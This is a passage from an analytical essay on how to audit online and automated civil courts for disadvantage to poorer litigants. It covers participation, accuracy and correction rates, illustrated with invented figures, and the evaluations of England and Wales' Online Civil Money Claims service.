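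When the judges find a mistake, the court should correct the decision without waiting for the person affected to apply, then search for other decisions with the same mistake. Abiri calls for remedies that fix rules as well as individual outcomes. Robodebt lacked such remedies for years. If the software ignored cash payments in nine of the 24 disagreements, the court should stop using it for cases involving cash payments until it is repaired, and reopen the earlier decisions in which a defendant mentioned cash.

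## Auditing a system for unequal treatment of poorer parties

To find out whether a system treats poorer people worse, an evaluator has to know how their cases would have ended in the old court and how they should have ended. The evaluator can seldom learn either from court statistics, and so has to plan the audit before the system opens.

### The audit, step by step

The evaluator should first establish how the old court really worked, including its defaults and hurried hearings, and compare the system with that rather than with an ideal trial. The best design introduces the system in randomly chosen courts first, so that the later courts serve as a control group. If that isn't possible, the court needs at least a year of records from before the launch. England and Wales spent £1.3 billion on modernising their courts from 2016, but Pilling, Hepner and colleagues (2026), in *HMCTS Reform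 Evaluation Thematic Report*, say a lack of baseline data hindered the evaluation.

The next step is to choose the group that every percentage refers to. For defendants, it should be everyone who is sued. If 1,000 people are sued, 300 respond and 270 of those get the right decision, the system is 90% accurate for people who took part, but that figure leaves out the other 700. Claimants are harder to count because people who had a good claim but never filed it leave no court record, so finding them requires a survey of the general public.

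Making a system easier to use also changes who files. Prescott and Sanchez cite research by Niblett and Yoon suggesting that lower barriers can crowd out the litigants who would benefit most from access. The evaluator should therefore compare claims of the same type and size from the same kind of claimant.

Third, the evaluator needs each party's income. Asking for it on the response form misses everyone who never responds. Tax or benefit records would be more complete, if the law allows researchers to link them to court files. The simplest substitute is the defendant's address. The court has one for nearly everyone, and statisticians can classify small neighbourhoods by their residents' typical jobs and education.

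Neighbourhood data make inequality look smaller than it is, because rich and poor people live near each other. Suppose 30% of poorer defendants respond to claims and 60% of better-off ones do. If 70% of defendants from poor areas are poor, and 20% of those from better-off areas are, the two areas' response rates will be 39% and 54%. The evaluator would see a gap of 15 percentage points when the true gap is 30.

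The fourth step is to follow every filed case until somebody pays, the claimant gives up, or a fixed period such as two years runs out. Cases still open need their own line in the results, because leaving them out makes a system look faster than it is. Each case should also keep the same reference number if it moves from the website to paper or from one court to another.

Finally, experts decide a sample of cases again without seeing the original result. A random sample can be used to estimate a court's overall error rate, but an audit of inequality needs enough cases from each income group to compare them. To distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10% reliably, the evaluator needs about 430 cases per group. For two groups, that takes about 860 hours if two experts each spend half an hour on every file. Someone should first remove addresses, employers and other clues to income, so that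 the experts' assumptions about poor people don't affect their decisions.

Defaults are the hardest part of this step because the file contains only the claimant's side. Staff have to contact the defendants, and many will not answer. Suppose they sample 500 defaults, reach 200 people and find that 60 had a valid defence. The true share for all 500 could be from 12%, if none of the other 300 had one, to 72%, if all of them did. Phone calls and home visits to narrow that range are worth paying for.

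### One measure for the whole process

The results of these steps can be combined into the chance that a defendant with a valid defence ends up winning:

p·a + (1 − p·a)·r

Here p is the chance that she takes part, a is the chance of a correct decision if she does, and r is the chance that somebody later corrects a wrong result. The first term, p·a, covers people who win at the first attempt. Everyone else loses at first, and a share r of them later win through an appeal, a reopened default or some other recourse.

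The figures below are invented.

| | Poorer defendants | Better-off defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Take part (p) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Correct decision after taking part (a) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Later correction (r) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Valid defences that succeed | 34% | 69% |

In the poorer group, 31.5% win at first (0.35 × 0.90). Of the remaining 68.5%, 3% get the result corrected, which adds about two percentage points. A valid defence is twice as likely to succeed if the defendant is better off, but an auditor who tested only the software would find it 90% accurate for both groups and conclude that it was fair.

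The next table changes one number at a time for the poorer group.

| Change | Valid defences that succeed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | – |
| Accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| Later correction rises from 0.03 to 0.15 | 41.8% | 8.2 |
| Taking part rises from 0.35 to 0.70 | 64.1% | 30.6 |

Removing nine-tenths of the software's errors adds only about 3 points, because most poorer defendants never reach the software, while doubling participation adds about 30. Making the same software improvement for both groups would widen the gap between them from 35 points to 37, because better-off defendants use the system more.

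The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Anyone who does not take part loses at first, however weak the claim.
- A defence is either valid or not, so the formula has no place for the Massachusetts woman who owes $1,200 of the $1,800.
- Nobody settles.
- People who defaulted and people who lost after taking part have the same chance of a later correction.
- New participants present their cases as well as the existing ones.

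The last assumption is probably too optimistic, because people who respond only after a third reminder may have fewer documents. If accuracy fell to 0.75 when participation doubled, 54% of poorer defendants' valid defences would succeed, which is still a gain of 20 percentage points.

The first assumption shows what a court could gain by checking claims before it enters a default. If this check caught one in five of the bad claims against people who stayed silent, the poorer group's figure would rise from 34% to 46%. That is about four times the gain from making the software almost perfect, and the check would help the poorer group more than the other.

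A court that rejected every claim would score 100% on this measure, so the evaluator should also calculate the chance that a claimant with a valid claim wins and is paid, again broken down by income.

An audit should report how often each group's valid defences succeed, and the gap between the groups. Suppose that valid defences succeeded 25% of the time for poorer defendants and 50% for better-off defendants in the old court, and that these rates rose to 34% and 69% under the automated system. Poorer defendants would be better off than before, as supporters of automation predict, but the gap would grow from 25 to 35 percentage points, as critics predict.

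### Online Civil Money Claims

The most thorough official audits I know of are of Online Civil Money Claims, an online dispute resolution service in England and Wales that does not use automated adjudication. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, opened it nationally in March 2018 to people and businesses without lawyers who claim up to £10,000.

The claimant completes a form and pays a fee online. According to *The English Online Court* (Cortes, 2022), court staff then print the claim and post it to the defendant, who can reply online or on paper. If the defendant doesn't reply, the claimant can get a default judgment. If she disputes the claim, a mediator may phone each side separately, and a judge decides if they cannot agree. People without lawyers had made more than 472,000 claims by April 2025, according to HMCTS's *Fact sheet*.

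HMCTS checks its services with access-to-justice assessments. It took the framework for these from Natalie Byrom's *Developing the Detail* (Legal Education Foundation, 2019), which lists four elements: access to the formal legal system, an effective hearing, a decision in accordance with law, and a remedy. But the list of questions in HMCTS (2024) shortens the third element to "access to a decision". The questions cover how long decisions take, who gets them and what kind they get, but not whether they are correct, so the assessments cover p in the formula but not a.

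HMCTS also treats equal results and waiting times across groups as a good sign. Comparing groups can show that one does worse than others, but not that the service fails them all equally.

The first assessment found that few defendants responded. *Digital Civil Courts* (Latham, 2023), a presentation by an HMCTS director, reported that 70% did not formally respond. HMCTS then interviewed defendants, including some who had ignored their claims. Some had no money and saw no point in replying. Others were dealing with a crisis and missed the deadline, received nothing until the judgment arrived, or had seen so many threats from creditors that they took the claim for another bluff. These reasons call for different remedies, since a clearer letter might persuade defendants who suspect a bluff but would not help those who never receive it.

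In the year to March 2024, defendants contested 37% of claims in the online service and 13% of small claims in the older systems. HMCTS warns against comparing the two directly. A difference in who brings the claims could produce this gap even if the online service had no effect. Suppose defendants contest 40% of claims brought by individuals and 10% of those brought by companies that sue in bulk, whichever system handles them. If individuals bring 90% of the claims in the online service and 10% in the older systems, the overall rates will be exactly 37% and 13%.

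The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025) is the most detailed study of the service. The consultancies Frontier Economics and IFF Research carried it out, using records of over 330,000 claims and a survey of 1,067 users. Some claimants had answered a separate questionnaire about their characteristics, so the researchers could compare waiting times between groups.

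| Claimants | Average days to first full hearing |
|---|---|
| Ethnic minority / white | 270 / 242 |
| Main language not English or Welsh / English or Welsh | 256 / 246 |
| Disabled / not disabled | 238 / 248 |

Mediation also succeeded less often for claimants from ethnic minorities (26% of referred cases) than for white claimants (32%). The researchers suggested that offering the service mainly in English might explain some of the differences by language. They had no explanation for the shorter wait among disabled claimants.

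Where people live explains much of the difference by ethnicity. HMCTS found that about eight in ten of the slowest fifth of courts were in London or the South East, where more people from ethnic minorities live. The Civil Justice Council (2025), which advises on the civil courts, repeated this finding to a parliamentary inquiry and said it remained concerned that the County Court did not serve people equally across the country. Adjusting for region would show where to fix the problem. But an evaluator who saw the gap shrink after the adjustment might conclude that the system was fair, even though claimants in London would still face long waits.

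Official accounts have sometimes been more favourable than the data. In May 2023 Latham reported no evidence of differences in outcomes or timeliness between groups, but by November HMCTS was reporting longer waits for ethnic minorities. Latham also said that 95% of users were satisfied. The later fact sheet gives 95% for claimants and 66% for defendants, so the earlier figure probably left out defendants.

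Speed is an equally ambiguous measure. The average time to a default judgment fell from 48 days in January 2020 to 33 in April 2022, which the Ministry of Justice's evaluation counts as an improvement. The change helps a claimant with a good case, but a defendant who was in hospital when the letter came had, on average, 15 fewer days to find it.

Two publications from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about the wider reform programme. Pilling and colleagues find strong evidence that digital services have helped make the system "just, proportionate, and accessible" for the public. The Nuffield Foundation's *Improving civil justice reform* (2026) refers to the programme's acknowledged failure to improve access to justice. Pilling and colleagues rely heavily on the experience of people who used the services, while the Nuffield report considers the whole population, including a reported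 3.6 million people a year with unmet legal needs. They could both be right, because people who use a digital service can have a good experience of it even if most people who need a court never reach one.

### Why these studies cannot answer the question about wealth

The published results for Online Civil Money Claims do not show whether poorer people win less often. The questionnaire covers the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, such as age, sex and disability, and income is not one of them. The survey did record income, but the Ministry of Justice's evaluation reports only one result by income: 40% of users with incomes under £14,000 relied mainly on a phone, compared with 26% of all users. Using a phone may have made it harder for them to read and upload documents, but the researchers did not publish their satisfaction or success rates separately.

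Defendants, who matter most here, are also largely missing from the data. Only about a third of eligible cases had any questionnaire answers, and these came from 52,459 claimants but only 11,397 defendants. The researchers therefore left defendants out of the comparison. Even if they had included them, they could not have calculated rates of response to claims by ethnicity or disability, because a defendant who ignores a claim never sees the questionnaire.

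The evaluation could not compare the service with the old court either, because the researchers had no usable data on paper claims or the earlier website. They also could not follow every case to the end, because staff moved cases that needed a hearing to an older system, and the records of what happened afterwards were poor. The study can therefore show how the online service changed over time, but not whether a defendant would have done better without it.

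The researchers also excluded cases with lawyers because lawyers had only recently gained access to the service. Officials said in a document published by UK Parliament that they did not collect and publish data on settlements broken down by whether the parties had lawyers. The public therefore cannot check whether people without lawyers settle for worse terms.

HMCTS came closer to measuring wealth in a different service, the single justice procedure for minor offences. It matched defendants' postcodes to neighbourhood types and compared how many defendants in each type entered a plea. These are some of its results for May to October 2023, though the Essex figures start in July.

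| Neighbourhood type | Vehicle licensing cases | Merseyrail fare cases | Essex Police cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired professionals | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| Semi-skilled and unskilled workforce | 22% | 10% | 47% |
| "Legacy communities", also linked to lower incomes | 17% | 5% | 31% |

This evidence on p includes people who never replied. Among people accused by Merseyrail, retired professionals were about five times as likely to respond as those from the areas with the lowest response rates. Income may not explain all of the difference between neighbourhoods, since they also differ in age and education. HMCTS has no matching figures for a or r, and lists reopened convictions and enforcement among the topics it still needs to study.

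The same method would work for civil claims, because every claim form has the defendant's address. HMCTS could apply it to several years of existing cases without surveying anyone.

Studies elsewhere have similar gaps. The Franklin County study had neighbourhood income data but did not report results by income, and British Columbia's tribunal does not report its users' incomes. Even with perfect income data, researchers would need to find out which defaulting defendants had a valid defence, which requires the expensive last step of the audit.

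In 2022, Cortes proposed a study of the English service that would have shown far more than the official studies, although the plan he described did not include deciding cases again. He and his colleagues wanted to examine 2,000 cases and another 400 that reached trial, survey users, and interview judges, court staff and about 60 people without lawyers. They planned to look at income and education as well as outcomes and enforcement. Cortes said getting access to court data and users was proving "quite challenging".

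The OECD's *Measuring and improving access to justice in court services* draws on the HMCTS model to help governments assess their own courts, so other countries may repeat the omission. Any government that adopts the model should add a measure of income and a test of accuracy.

### Data to publish

A court can let outsiders do much of the audit by publishing the right data. Legal Futures' *HMCTS must collect user data to ensure digital courts work* reports that Byrom listed 13 characteristics as the minimum for measuring vulnerability, including education and whether English is a foreign language. For debt cases, the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection and Court-Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023) recommends measuring default, settlement and garnishment rates before and after a court goes online. The table combines the Center's suggestions with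 what the audit needs.

| Data | What it helps an evaluator find |
|---|---|
| Claims filed, delivered and answered, by month and by channel | Where defendants drop out |
| Defaults, by type of claimant and neighbourhood income | Whether silence costs poorer people more |
| Results of contested cases, with and without lawyers | Whether representation changes who wins |
| Amount awarded or agreed, as a share of the amount claimed | Whether weaker parties give up more |
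| Requests to reopen or appeal, and their results | How often people get mistakes corrected |
| Payments made, wages taken and claims abandoned | What the decision was worth in the end |
| Error rates from blind re-decision, by income group | Whether the decisions themselves are unequal |
| Dates of changes to the software, forms and notices | What might have caused a sudden shift |

The court should publish these as individual case records with names removed, or as tables detailed enough to combine two characteristics, such as income and type of claimant. It will have to merge very small groups, because a neighbour could otherwise identify the one disabled defendant sued by a particular landlord. It also needs figures from before the launch for the first seven rows.

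### Signs of trouble

One warning sign is a rise in defaults only in repeat players' cases, as happened in West Valley City. If the website confused defendants in general, defaults should also rise when individuals sue. A rise only in lenders' cases suggests that lenders are pursuing more claims to judgment, or that the people they sue find the site harder to use. The evaluator can test the first explanation by counting lapsed claims and the second by comparing defendants from similar neighbourhoods.

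A sudden change in how many people use one channel can reveal a technical fault. In late 2022, people accused of vehicle licensing offences in England and Wales began getting error messages when they tried to plead online. The share who pleaded online fell from 15% in November to 7% in January, and HMCTS did not fix the fault until mid-April. More people pleaded by post instead, so the total plea rate dipped and then mostly recovered. Someone monitoring only the total could have mistaken the dip for a seasonal lull.

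An audit should examine settlements as closely as judgments. If defendants without lawyers typically agree to pay 98% of the claim while those with lawyers pay 70%, a high settlement rate may mean that people are giving in. The difference might also arise because defendants who hire lawyers have stronger cases, so the evaluator should include settled cases in the blind sample.

Participation can also rise overall while poorer defendants fall further behind. If response rates rise from 60% to 75% in better-off areas and from 30% to 33% in poorer ones, the court will report a success unless it publishes the two rates separately.

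A court should decide before the launch which results will trigger an investigation, because officials can explain away almost any number once they have seen it. HMCTS set a trigger for probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate, only after the service was running. It found that it was reissuing about 2% of grants, then decided to investigate if the rate rose above 3%. A small claims court could set a similar limit on the gap in default rates between poorer and better-off neighbourhoods. For example, if the gap were more than five percentage points wider than under the old court, the new one would stop entering defaults automatically and have staff phone a sample of the defendants.
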